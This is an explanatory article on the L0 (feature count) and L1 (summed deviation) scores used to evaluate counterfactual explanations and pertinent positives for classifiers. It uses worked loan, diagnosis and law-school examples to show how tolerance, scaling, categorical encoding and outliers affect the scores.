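# Measuring the sparsity and closeness of explanations with L0 and L1 scores

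## What counterfactuals and pertinent positives are, and what the two scores measure

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a class, such as flu or pneumonia, or loan approved or rejected. Its input is a feature vector, a list of numbers that each describe one feature of the case, such as a patient's temperature or an applicant's income. Many classifiers combine so many learned numbers that nobody can find the reason for a prediction by inspecting the model. One family of methods instead explains a single prediction by comparing the original input with an altered feature vector, without examining the model's internals.

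A counterfactual is a changed version of the original input that gets a different prediction, so it shows what would have had to be different. A pertinent positive is a reduced version of the original input, with most features switched off, that keeps the original prediction. It shows which part of the input was enough for that prediction.

Researchers have no common standard for grading explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the automatic measures of explanation quality from 362 publications into 41 groups. For counterfactuals and pertinent positives, however, researchers routinely use two measures. The L0 score counts features, and the L1 score adds up how far the feature values are from those of the original input.

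### The flu example

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the vocabulary with a diagnosis. A patient who has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu. Sputum and chills would have pointed to pneumonia.

The symptoms can be written as a vector, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, in the order cough, cold, fever, sputum, chills. The original input is then (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Changing the last two entries to 1 gives the counterfactual (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which a classifier that follows the doctors would label pneumonia. The pertinent negative is the addition of sputum and chills, the symptoms whose absence the original diagnosis depends on.

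The pertinent positive consists of cough, cold and fever, which are all the symptoms the patient has. Suppose the record had a sixth entry for headache, also set to 1. If the classifier still returned flu with headache set to 0, the pertinent positive would leave out headache and keep the other three symptoms.

Cough, cold and fever also fit pneumonia, but every entry in a feature vector must have a value. A pertinent positive with zeros for sputum and chills therefore describes a patient who does not have them, not one who was never asked about them. This means that every pertinent positive needs a baseline for each feature, the value at which the feature counts as absent. Zero is a natural baseline for symptoms but a poor one for blood pressure or age, so Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, let the user supply other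 values. If the user supplies none, they use the median for a numerical feature and the most common value for a categorical one.

### Where the ideas came from

Explanation by contrast is older than machine learning. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points to earlier work in philosophy, psychology, causal inference and data mining. But most of the papers it covers cite *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) as the start of the present discussion. The 2017 paper is largely about European data protection law. Its standard example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000.

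From philosophy Wachter and colleagues took the notion of the closest possible world: an ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible. They turned this into a search. Hold the trained model f fixed, choose a target prediction y′, and look for the input x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term shrinks as the prediction approaches the target. The second is the distance between x′ and the original input x. The search raises the weight λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. They proposed measuring distance as the sum of absolute deviations, with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their median), partly because minimising such a sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to communicate.

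The closest earlier work they could find in machine learning was by David Martens and Foster Provost, on document classification. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) restates Martens and Provost's definition of an explanation as a minimal set of features whose removal changes the predicted class. Such an explanation is a counterfactual that can only remove features. For a web page classified as adult content, it would be a minimal set of words whose removal stops the page from being classified that way.

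The terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" come from medicine. In a teaching sheet from Loyola University Chicago, students are told to list both under every diagnosis they consider. In the sheet's example of a patient with chest pain, the pertinent positives for a possible acute coronary syndrome are pain behind the breastbone, pain radiating to the neck and a family history of coronary disease. Dhurandhar and colleagues gave the terms a stricter meaning, in which a pertinent positive must be minimal and sufficient by itself for the classifier to return the same class. Their method finds pertinent positives only by deleting from the input and pertinent negatives only by adding to it. For an image of a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of pixels that still looks like a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into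 a 5.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, dropped the rule that a pertinent negative may only add to the input, and defined it as any small change δ that leads to a different prediction. With x′ = x + δ, finding a small pertinent negative is the same problem as finding a close counterfactual, so the same methods work for both. Pertinent positives do not reduce to counterfactuals in this way, and for these Artelt and Hammer defined two scores, one for sparsity and one for closeness. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, had already defined measures of validity, proximity and sparsity for counterfactuals.

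### The two scores

For a counterfactual x′ of an original input x, the L0 score is the number of features that differ between the two:

L0 = number of features i with x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ

The L1 score is the sum of the absolute differences over all features:

L1 = Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Lower is better for both scores. A low L0 score means the counterfactual is sparse, so it changes few features, and a low L1 score means it is close to the original input. The pneumonia counterfactual above scores 2 on both, since two entries change by 1 each. The scores always agree when every feature is a yes or no. They can differ when features can change by different amounts. L1 then also depends on the units, so most authors rescale the features before adding up the changes.

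For a pertinent positive, Artelt and Hammer count the features that the explanation has managed to switch off:

L0 = (features of x not at baseline) − (features of x′ not at baseline)

Here a high number is better. One can equally count the features that remain, the kept features, and then a low number is better. For a given input the two counts carry the same information. The L1 score of a pertinent positive adds up deviations from the original input over the kept features only, and low is better:

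L1 = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, over the kept features i

This sum is not always zero, because a pertinent positive may keep a feature but reduce its value. For example, an income could stay above average in the explanation but be lower than the applicant's actual income.

Papers use different names for these scores. *NICE* (2021), which presents a method for finding counterfactuals, defines sparsity as the L0 distance, as most authors do, but the sampling method *ACE* (2025) calls an L1 distance sparsity. "Proximity" usually means distance from the original input, though papers measure that distance differently. *FlowCF* (2026), a recent generator of counterfactuals for tabular data, uses L1 for numerical features, and the benchmark *CEL* (2026) uses the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares. Artelt and Hammer use "closeness" for nearness to the original input, whereas Liedeker, Ell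 and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, reserve it for the distance between a counterfactual and its nearest neighbours in the training data. Mothilal and colleagues reverse their scores so that higher values are always better, so a high score can be good in one paper and bad in another.

### Validity comes first

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it a different class from the original input, or the particular class the user asked for. A pertinent positive is valid if the model gives it the same class as the original input. Neither score measures validity. The original input, returned unchanged as a counterfactual, scores 0 on both L0 and L1, which is lower than any valid counterfactual can score. Likewise, a vector with every feature at its baseline value is the sparsest possible pertinent positive, whatever class the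 model gives it.

Artelt and Hammer write the condition into the search as a constraint, so that any solution satisfies it. Dhurandhar and colleagues checked it afterwards by running the classifiers on the pertinent positives and on the inputs with the pertinent negatives added. In every case on three datasets, the class stayed the same for the pertinent positives and switched for the inputs with pertinent negatives. *FlowCF* reports the share of valid counterfactuals separately and averages the other scores over the valid ones.

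Attempts to find a counterfactual can often fail. Liedeker and colleagues ran one established method on every test case of three datasets and obtained valid counterfactuals for fewer than half the cases in each: 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in a dataset on obesity, and 25 of 60 heart patients. The scores of a failed attempt can't be treated as scores of an explanation.

### Sparse compared with what

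"Sparse" means something different for each of the two kinds of explanation. A sparse counterfactual differs from the original input in few features, while a sparse pertinent positive differs from the baseline in few features and so usually differs from the original input in many. For example, if an input has 30 features and none is at its baseline value, a counterfactual that changes two features leaves 28 as they were, but a pertinent positive that keeps two features changes the other 28.

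The 2018 method already had this difference, although the notation makes it hard to see. Dhurandhar and colleagues penalize the size of a vector δ in the same way in both searches. For a pertinent negative, δ is the change added to the input, so the penalty keeps the result close to the original. For a pertinent positive, δ is what remains of the input after the deletions, so the penalty moves the result closer to a blank. The 2019 version makes the difference explicit by defining a pertinent positive as the sparsest example relative to the baseline values and a pertinent negative as the example closest to the original input.

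Validity also works in opposite directions for the two kinds of explanation. The original input is not a valid counterfactual of itself, so the search has to move away from it, and both scores favour moving as little as possible. But the original input is a valid pertinent positive of itself, with an L1 score of 0, and is useless only because it leaves nothing out. The search for a pertinent positive therefore removes as many features as it can while the explanation stays valid. Its L1 score is summed over only the kept features. If it were summed over all features, as it is for a counterfactual, every feature switched off would add its whole distance from the baseline, and the sparsest explanations would look the worst.

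### A loan example

A classifier small enough to work through by hand makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose a bank describes each applicant by income, savings, years in the current job and length of credit history. It standardises all four, so that 0 is the average among applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The bank then computes

total = 2 × income + savings + years in job + 0.5 × credit history − 1

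and approves the loan when the total is at least 0. A standard deviation of income counts for twice as much as one of savings or of years in the job, and for four times as much as one of credit history.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Years in job | Credit history | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | rejected |
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | approved |
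| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.4 | approved |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | rejected |

R is the applicant who needs a counterfactual, which is a set of changes that would bring the total up to 0. We want to know how many features those changes involve and how far the features move. Any of the four features may change. The stricter 2019 definition of a pertinent negative would be awkward here, because it requires values at least as far from the baseline as the original ones. It rules out raising R's savings from half a standard deviation below average to the average, because that moves them towards the baseline.

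Applicants A and B illustrate pertinent positives, with the average as the baseline value of every feature. Their totals are almost equal, but A has a high income, while B has an income barely above average and very large savings. The bank rejects the average applicant, so at least one feature has to stay away from its average for A or B to remain approved. If the bank approved the average applicant, all four features could be set to their averages and an empty pertinent positive would be valid. The task is to find which features have to stay away from their averages and how much of their original values they need to keep.

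## Counting features: the L0 score

Papers usually write the L0 score of a counterfactual as ‖x′ − x‖₀, the number of entries of x′ − x that are not zero. Applicant R, whom the bank rejected with a total of −2.5, could get the loan in several ways:

| Change to R | New total | Decision | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 1.25 | 0 | approved | 1 |
| Income up by 3 | 3.5 | approved | 1 |
| Savings up by 2.5 | 0 | approved | 1 |
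| Income up by 0.625 and savings up by 1.25 | 0 | approved | 2 |

Many papers divide the count by the total number of features, which gives a share between 0 and 1. This makes it easier to average over datasets with different numbers of features, but the share is harder to interpret. Three changed features are a quarter of the features in a dataset with 12 and a tenth in one with 30, although the person has three things to change in both cases. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, calls the raw number more human-friendly for this reason.

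### Why L0 is not a norm

L0 is a proper distance between two inputs, known as the Hamming distance, because it is zero only when nothing has changed, and the count for two changes made one after the other is never more than the sum of their counts. Papers often call L0 a norm, which is a measure of a vector's length. It meets every requirement for a norm except that doubling a vector must double its norm. Doubling every change in a counterfactual leaves the number of changes the same.

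The name L0 comes from the Lp norms, which raise each absolute change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the sum of absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. As p approaches 0, the p-th power of any nonzero change approaches 1, while the p-th power of zero stays at 0, so the sum of the powers approaches the number of changed features.

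Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025), in *DiCoFlex*, use p = 0.01 as a practical substitute for the count. At that value a change of 0.01 contributes 0.955 to the sum and a change of 10 contributes 1.023, so a thousandfold difference in size barely affects the sum. They train a generative model on pairs, each made up of an input and one of its nearest neighbours in the other class. Measuring nearness with p = 0.01 favours neighbours that differ in few features. Compared with Euclidean distance, this lowered the share of numerical features changed on all five of their datasets, from 0.50 to 0.35 in the best case, but raised the share of categorical features changed on four of them.

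### Why the count is hard to minimise

L0 is not continuous. Any rise in R's income, however small or large, changes the count from 0 to 1. Gradient descent improves a candidate by taking small steps in the direction that lowers the score, but L0 is flat everywhere except at the jump, so it provides no direction to follow.

L0 is not convex either. For a convex function, the value halfway between two points is never more than the average of the values at those points. The counterfactual in the last row of the table is halfway between those in the first and third rows, but it has an L0 score of 2, while they each have a score of 1. A search that blends two sparse counterfactuals can therefore produce one that is valid but less sparse.

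Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, leaves the count out of the function it minimises because the count is non-convex, and deals with sparsity afterwards. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) includes the count in its function. Adding the count to a search that already rewarded validity and closeness lowered the share of changed features from 0.19 to 0.16 on credit data and from 0.51 to 0.31 on fetal heart-rate data, but left it at 0.25 on obesity data. Since the count gives gradient descent no direction, the gains may have come from another part of the method, which reruns unsatisfactory searches and keeps the result with the lowest total.

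*NICE* uses a gradient-free method that finds the nearest training case the model correctly assigns to a different class. It then copies that case's values into the original input one feature at a time, so each step adds one to the L0 score. The version that aims for sparsity always copies the feature that changes the prediction most, and stops as soon as the class changes.

### What the count captures and what it ignores

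The L0 score counts the features an explanation changes, which is the number of things a person has to be told. *NICE* argues for keeping it low on the grounds that people can process only about five to nine pieces of information at once. A low score matters most when a model has many features. This limit doesn't establish whether people prefer explanations with fewer changes.

The count ignores the size of each change. *NICE* calls it a very rough measure of distance and gives the example of two loan explanations, one suggesting a raise of $200 and the other $10,000. Anyone would prefer the first, but both score 1. The first two rows of the table have the same problem, since R gains nothing from the larger raise.

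The number of changed features and the size of the changes can also vary separately in practice. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports both for counterfactuals about flights. The median counterfactual changed five features in three of the four scenarios tested and three features in the other. In all four, the departure delay changed by more than any other feature, but the counts do not measure this.

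L0 also treats all features as equally easy to change. This is a particular problem for categorical features, because many authors have no finer measure for them. Mothilal and colleagues assign a distance of 1 to any change of category and 0 to no change, so closeness and sparsity are the same for these features. They point out that getting a new degree is much harder than most other changes of category, and that the frequency of each education level in the data does not reflect this difficulty.

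### Tolerance

An exact count of changed features can be misleading when features are numerical. Mothilal et al. and Sanderson et al. both start their searches from random values, so a numerical feature usually doesn't begin at its original value. The search may bring it very close to that value without reaching it.

In one of the credit examples that Sanderson and colleagues print, the original income is 200.01 and the counterfactual income is 200.00. Six of the 14 features differ, or five if we ignore income. Age differs by 0.7 years, and ignoring that too leaves four. In their first fetal heart-rate example, all 22 numerical features differ from the original. Seven of them differ by less than a millionth, and their original values are tiny numbers such as −4.6 × 10⁻¹¹, presumably zeros with rounding errors. The L0 score is 22 if we count every difference and 15 if we ignore those seven.

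The usual remedy is a tolerance ε, below which a difference does not count:

L0 with tolerance = number of features i with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| > ε

There is no agreed value for ε. *FlowCF* uses no ε and counts every difference. Sanderson and colleagues let the user choose ε but do not report the value they used for their own scores. Furman and colleagues count a numerical feature only if it changes by more than 5% of its range.

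A tolerance based on the range depends heavily on extreme values. Take the applicant who would have got a loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. If incomes in the data run from zero to £200,000, the tolerance is £10,000 and the £15,000 increase counts as a change. If a single applicant earns £1 million, the tolerance becomes £50,000 and the same increase no longer counts, so the explanation has an L0 score of 0.

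Counts can be high even when tiny differences are ignored. Furman and colleagues found that, with the 5% tolerance, the 2017 method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell changed between 70% and 99% of the numerical features, depending on the dataset, and none of the categorical ones. On a bank marketing dataset with seven numerical and nine categorical features, it changed 96% of the numerical features, or about 42% of all features. The combined figure describes neither kind of feature well, which is a good reason to report the two kinds separately, as Furman and colleagues and *FlowCF* do.

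### Restoring small changes

Mothilal and colleagues change the explanation itself, whereas a tolerance changes only the score. After their search finds a counterfactual, they reset numerical features that differ only slightly from the original to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the counterfactual stays valid. Each feature has its own threshold for what counts as a slight difference. They considered using the median absolute deviation, but found that it can be large for features that vary a lot. They therefore use the smaller of that deviation and the 10th percentile of the distances between the feature's values and its median, excluding values equal to the median.

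The restoring step made the counterfactuals sparser on all four datasets and brought them closer to the original input. It also made them vary less in which features they changed.

Unlike a tolerance, the restoring step checks the result against the model. Suppose a search raises R's income by 1.2 and both savings and years in the job by 0.05. The total is then exactly 0 and the bank approves the loan. With a tolerance of 0.1, the L0 score is 1, which suggests that the raise in income is enough. But with that raise alone, the total is −0.1 and the bank still rejects R. Undoing either of the small changes would lower the total to −0.05, so the restoring step would keep both and the score would stay at 3. If the search had raised income by 1.3, both small changes could be undone and the score would correctly fall to 1.

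### Categories and overlapping columns

The count also depends on how the data represents each feature. Most models need numbers as input, so developers often use one-hot encoding, which turns a categorical feature into one column for each category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Suppose the bank also records whether an applicant rents, owns a home or lives with family. A tenant is then (1, 0, 0) and an owner is (0, 1, 0). Moving from renting to owning changes two columns, so a count over columns gives 2, while a change in income gives 1.

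Counting the original features instead of the one-hot columns solves this problem. *NICE* compares categories directly, so a different category adds 1 to the distance however many categories the feature has. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) keeps the one-hot columns but treats each feature's columns as a block when it measures distance.

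It is harder to correct for features that overlap because they record the same fact. The fetal heart-rate data includes a histogram's minimum, maximum and width (the maximum minus the minimum), which are 98, 161 and 63 in the original input. Changing only one end of the histogram also changes the width, so a consistent counterfactual that alters either end has to change at least two features. A counterfactual that changes only the maximum gets a better L0 score, although no recording could have those values. Searches do break such relations. In the first counterfactual that Sanderson and colleagues print for this data, the minimum is higher than the maximum.

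A change to one feature can also require several changes in practice. In the lending data that Mothilal and colleagues use, one feature is the grade that the lender gave the loan. A better grade counts as one change, but a borrower would probably have to improve several things to get it. Dembinsky and colleagues note that for counterfactuals in the form of rules, one can count the rules that change instead of the features.

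### The smallest set and a set that cannot shrink

A set of changed features can be minimal in two senses: no valid counterfactual changes fewer features, or no valid counterfactual changes only a proper subset of that set. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) distinguishes the two, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines a separate type of explainer for each.

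Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job and also has savings or a guarantor. An applicant with all three gets the loan, and we want a counterfactual in which the lender says no. Taking away the job is enough, so the smallest set has one feature. Taking away both the savings and the guarantor also works. The applicant would still get the loan after losing only one of the two. This second set therefore cannot be made smaller, even though its L0 score is 2.

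Amgoud and Cooper, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that every smallest set is also a set that cannot shrink. The reverse does not hold, but a counterexample needs at least three features. With only two, if the set containing both cannot shrink, then neither feature is enough alone, so the smallest set also has two features.

Whether the set of changed features can shrink also depends on whether the remaining changes may take new values. In the example where R's income rises by 1.2, undoing either small change makes the counterfactual invalid, so the set of three features cannot shrink if the other values stay fixed. Amgoud and Cooper's definition allows new values, so the set can shrink, because raising income by 1.25 is enough by itself.

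Some methods return a set that fails even the weaker standard. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) requires, in its definition of a counterfactual explanation, that no change be superfluous, but one of its generated explanations changes the person's occupation even though the other changes were enough to alter the class. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls an explanation weak if it guarantees the different prediction but may include more features than necessary.

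The L0 score of a counterfactual is an upper limit on how many features have to change. A high score can mean that the model's decision is hard to alter, or only that the search did not find a sparser solution. Telling these apart can take a lot of computation. Bassan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the smallest set of features can be found efficiently for decision trees, but that the problem is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints* (Ruiz-Torrubiano, 2024) builds a limit on the number of changed features into the search. Starting with a limit of one and raising it until a counterfactual appears would give the smallest number, provided the search at each limit was exhaustive.

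## Summing deviations: the L1 score

A raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 have the same L0 score. The L1 score tells them apart, because it adds up how far each feature moves. A weighted version multiplies each change by a positive weight wᵢ before adding:

weighted L1 = Σᵢ wᵢ · |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Statisticians call this sum the Manhattan or city-block distance. According to the review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), work on counterfactuals has explored it more than any other distance. The usual weight is 1 divided by a measure of how much the feature varies in the training data. Someone who can only query the model does not have that data, but can set every weight to 1, which gives the plain sum. Artelt and Hammer mention this option in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019). Some researchers report an average instead, such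 as Mothilal and colleagues, who divide the total by the number of numerical features.

### How the change is spread

Suppose one change raises applicant R's income by 1.2 and another raises all four of R's features by 0.3 each. Neither is enough to get R the loan, but they show what the sum leaves out:

| Change | L0 | L1 | Euclidean distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
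| All four features up by 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The L1 score is 1.2 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether one feature changed a lot or several changed a little. Searches that minimise L1 tend to change few features, but a low score doesn't guarantee that few changed. Seeing how the change is spread also requires the L0 score or the list of changes.

One practical advantage of L1 over the Euclidean distance is that the score is a sum with one term per feature, so anyone with the two inputs can work out how much each feature contributed. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024) call this property additivity in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*.

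### Why features need one scale

R's total is −2.5, and R can get the loan by raising income alone by 1.25 or savings alone by 2.5, so income is the closer option. Now suppose the bank records savings in units four times larger. R's savings become −0.125 instead of −0.5, and the bank multiplies savings by 4 in its formula, so every applicant keeps the same total. R now needs to raise savings by 0.625.

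| Option for R | L0 | L1 in the old units | L1 in the new units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income alone | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Raise savings alone | 1 | 2.5 | 0.625 |

Savings is now the closest option, even though the model's decisions, the L0 scores and the amount of money R has to save are all unchanged. Switching between everyday units has the same effect. A raise from £30,000 to £45,000 adds 15,000 to the plain sum if the data is in pounds and 15 if it is in thousands of pounds, while an extra year in the job adds 1 in both cases.

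Hennig (2019), in *Minkowski distances and standardisation for clustering and classification on high dimensional data*, points out that this problem affects the whole family of distances that includes L1 and the Euclidean distance, and that features with more variation generally have more influence on the result. Dividing each feature by a measure of its spread solves the problem. In the new units, the standard deviation of savings is 0.25 instead of 1, and 0.625 divided by 0.25 is again 2.5. Subtracting the average, as the bank also does, does not affect the score, because the average cancels out in the difference between two values.

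### Dividing by the MAD, the standard deviation or the range

The divisor is usually the median absolute deviation (MAD), the standard deviation or the range, which is the highest value minus the lowest. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021), for instance, offers a choice between the MAD and the range.

The choice matters most when the data contains extreme values. For example, if nine applicants have incomes of 20, 24, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34, 36 and 40 thousand pounds, the median is 30. The sorted distances from the median are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 10 and 10. The middle distance is 4, so the MAD is £4,000. If the last applicant earns £400,000 instead of £40,000, the largest distance grows to 370, but the MAD is still £4,000.

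| Divisor | Value without the outlier | Value with the outlier | Score of a £15,000 raise without the outlier | Score with the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | £4,000 | £4,000 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Standard deviation | £6,200 | £124,000 | 2.40 | 0.12 |
| Range | £20,000 | £380,000 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

With the standard deviation or the range, one rich applicant reduces the score for anyone else's raise to about a twentieth of what it was. A search for the closest counterfactual would then favour raising income over changing other features. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly because it resists outliers. Hennig cautions that the outlier is still in the data, even though it doesn't affect the MAD. If the applicant with £400,000 is the one who needs an explanation, a counterfactual with an income of £45,000 scores 89 for income alone, which would outweigh any other change.

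Even without outliers, dividing each feature by the same measure of spread doesn't make the features count equally. Van de Velden and colleagues simulated features with different distributions and calculated the average distance between two cases after scaling. With samples of 500, range scaling gave 0.33 for evenly spread values, 0.19 for a normal distribution and 0.09 for a strongly skewed one. The standard deviation gave more similar results, at 1.15, 1.13 and 0.77. The interquartile range, which like the MAD depends on the middle of the data, gave 0.67, 0.84 and 1.49, so the skewed feature counted most.

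The divisor can therefore change which option is closest, just as the units can. R's income and savings both have a standard deviation of 1, so raising income alone scores 1.25, raising savings alone scores 2.5, and income is closer. But suppose incomes have long tails and a MAD of 0.4, while savings fall into two separate groups and have a MAD of 0.9. Dividing by the MAD gives 1.25 / 0.4 = 3.1 for income and 2.5 / 0.9 = 2.8 for savings, so savings is closer.

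With all three divisors, a change of a given size also adds less to the score if the feature varies a lot between people. Wachter and colleagues consider this desirable, and *Latent-CF* (2020) describes the MAD as encouraging changes to features that vary and discouraging changes to those that don't. The notes to an older release of DiCE, the software of Mothilal and colleagues, suggest deviation from the median as a measure of how hard a feature is to change. But variation between people is a poor guide to what one person can change, since features such as age vary widely and can't be chosen. DiCE lets users replace the default weights with their own.

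### The law-school example

Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades to show how the choice of distance affects counterfactuals. The network's inputs are race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school and the score on the entrance exam (LSAT). They looked for counterfactuals with an average predicted grade, using three distances in turn: the squared Euclidean distance in raw units, the same distance scaled by the standard deviation, and the L1 distance weighted by the MAD.

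The data codes race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the searches returned values such as −1.0. The researchers therefore ran each search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. These are the results for three of their five students, with the GPA first and the LSAT score second:

| Student | Original input | Squared distance, raw units | Squared distance, scaled | L1 weighted by the MAD |
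|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Student 3 is black, and all three counterfactuals for this student also change race to white. The other two students are white in every column.

In raw units, a one-point change in GPA adds as much to the distance as a one-point change in LSAT score, although LSAT scores vary far more. The search therefore changes GPA drastically, to below zero for student 2 and to 8.4 for student 5, on what is normally a four-point scale. Unweighted L1 would not have solved this. Of the three counterfactuals for student 5, the one with the impossible GPA is the closest, with an unweighted L1 score of 8.0, compared with 16.0 and 16.6 for the other two.

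Scaling by the standard deviation keeps every student's GPA within 0.2 points of the original. The paper's formula divides each squared difference by the standard deviation, not by its square, so the units don't fully cancel. If LSAT scores were ten times larger, the LSAT term would be ten times larger too.

With the MAD-weighted L1, none of the five GPAs changes. Wachter and colleagues attribute such sparse results to the L1 norm. That is plausible, but the last step replaces both squares with absolute values and the standard deviation with the MAD, so the tables don't show how much each replacement contributed. *CERTIFAI* (2019), which presents another method for finding counterfactuals, cites the 2017 paper as demonstrating that L1 with the MAD is better than L1 or L2 alone, but none of the three law-school tables uses L1 alone.

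### When the MAD is zero

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) reports that 6% of the students in the law-school data identified as black. Out of every 100 students, 94 have a 0 for race and 6 have a 1. The median is 0, and 94 of the 100 distances from it are also 0, so the MAD is 0. Dividing by it would make the score for any change of race infinite. The same problem arises for any feature where more than half of the people have the same value, such as the number of missed payments when most people have missed none. The standard deviation and the range are zero only if everyone has the same value.

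The MAD of a yes/no feature is zero, except possibly when the values are split exactly evenly. In that case, if the software averages the two middle values, the median is 0.5, every value is 0.5 away from it, and the MAD is 0.5. Russell and *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) both state that the MAD is always zero, though Russell calls the even split ill-defined in a footnote.

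Wachter and colleagues do not explain how they weighted race, but they must have used a finite weight, because race changes in their L1 results. Russell, a co-author of the 2017 paper, later replaced the MAD of yes/no features with the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, to make it comparable with the MADs of the other features. For a normal distribution the MAD is 0.674 standard deviations, so the constant should be 0.674. Russell's later paper gives the formula for 0.674 but prints its value as 1.48, which is 1 divided by 0.674. The standard deviation of race in this data is 0.24, so a change of race adds 6.2 to the L1 score with a constant of 0.674 and 2.8 with 1.48.

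With either constant, a change of race adds about twice as much to the score as it would if half the students were black. This larger penalty can hide discrimination. Russell notes that the 2017 method penalised changes of race so heavily that it revealed the model's racial bias only in the counterfactuals for black students. With a slightly less biased model, the method might have changed only LSAT scores and never revealed the bias.

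DiCE uses the inverse of the MAD as its default weight. If a MAD is zero or less, the software "returns a practical value instead", according to its documentation, but the entry does not specify the value. If it is 1, one more missed payment adds 1 to the sum, but if it is 0.1, that payment adds 10.

### One feature in raw units

In *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022) compared their method with DiCE on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. With a decision tree as the model, the average closeness score for numerical features was −91,507 for DiCE and −13,995 for their method. The scores are negative because the paper used the reversed measures of Mothilal and colleagues.

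The formula of Mothilal and colleagues divides each change by the feature's MAD, so a score of −91,507 would mean that the average numerical feature had moved by more than 90,000 MADs. A simpler explanation is that the score is a sum in raw units, dominated by a feature with very large values. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* gives the ranges of age and weekly working hours as 17 to 90 and 1 to 99, so these two features can add at most 73 + 98 = 171 to a raw sum. Other features would have to supply at least 99.8% of the score.

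Maragno and colleagues don't break the Adult score down by feature, but they print enough detail to test the explanation on another dataset, German Credit. Their first counterfactual for one applicant changes four numerical features:

| Feature | Original input | Counterfactual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration in months | 24.0 | 15.02 | 8.98 |
| Credit amount | 1371.26 | −333.52 | 1704.78 |
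| Instalment rate | 4.0 | 3.86 | 0.14 |
| Age | 25.0 | 27.04 | 2.04 |
| Sum | | | 1715.94 |

The reported score is −1715.94. It is therefore a plain sum in raw units, not divided by the MAD or averaged over features. The credit amount accounts for 99% of it. Another counterfactual changes only the duration, from 24 months to 7.12, and scores −16.88, which is again the raw change. By this measure, it is about a hundred times closer than the first.

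A third counterfactual changes only the applicant's age, from 25 to 75.52. This adds 50.52 to the sum, about as much as changing the credit amount by 51 marks. The Adult scores almost certainly come from the same calculation. If so, they mainly reflect how far each method moved one or a few features with large values.

A remark by Mothilal and colleagues may have caused some of the confusion. They rescale numerical features to between 0 and 1 when they generate counterfactuals, but write that they evaluate on the original scale because it makes the distances easier to interpret. If they divide by the MAD, the scale makes no difference, since rescaling a feature changes its distances and its MAD by the same factor. The remark makes sense only for distances that aren't divided by the MAD.

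### Categorical features

A change of category, such as moving from renting to owning a home, has no numerical size to add to the sum. The simplest solution, used by Mothilal and colleagues, is to add 1 for any change of category. A plain L1 sum over one-hot columns would add 2, as would a count of the changed columns.

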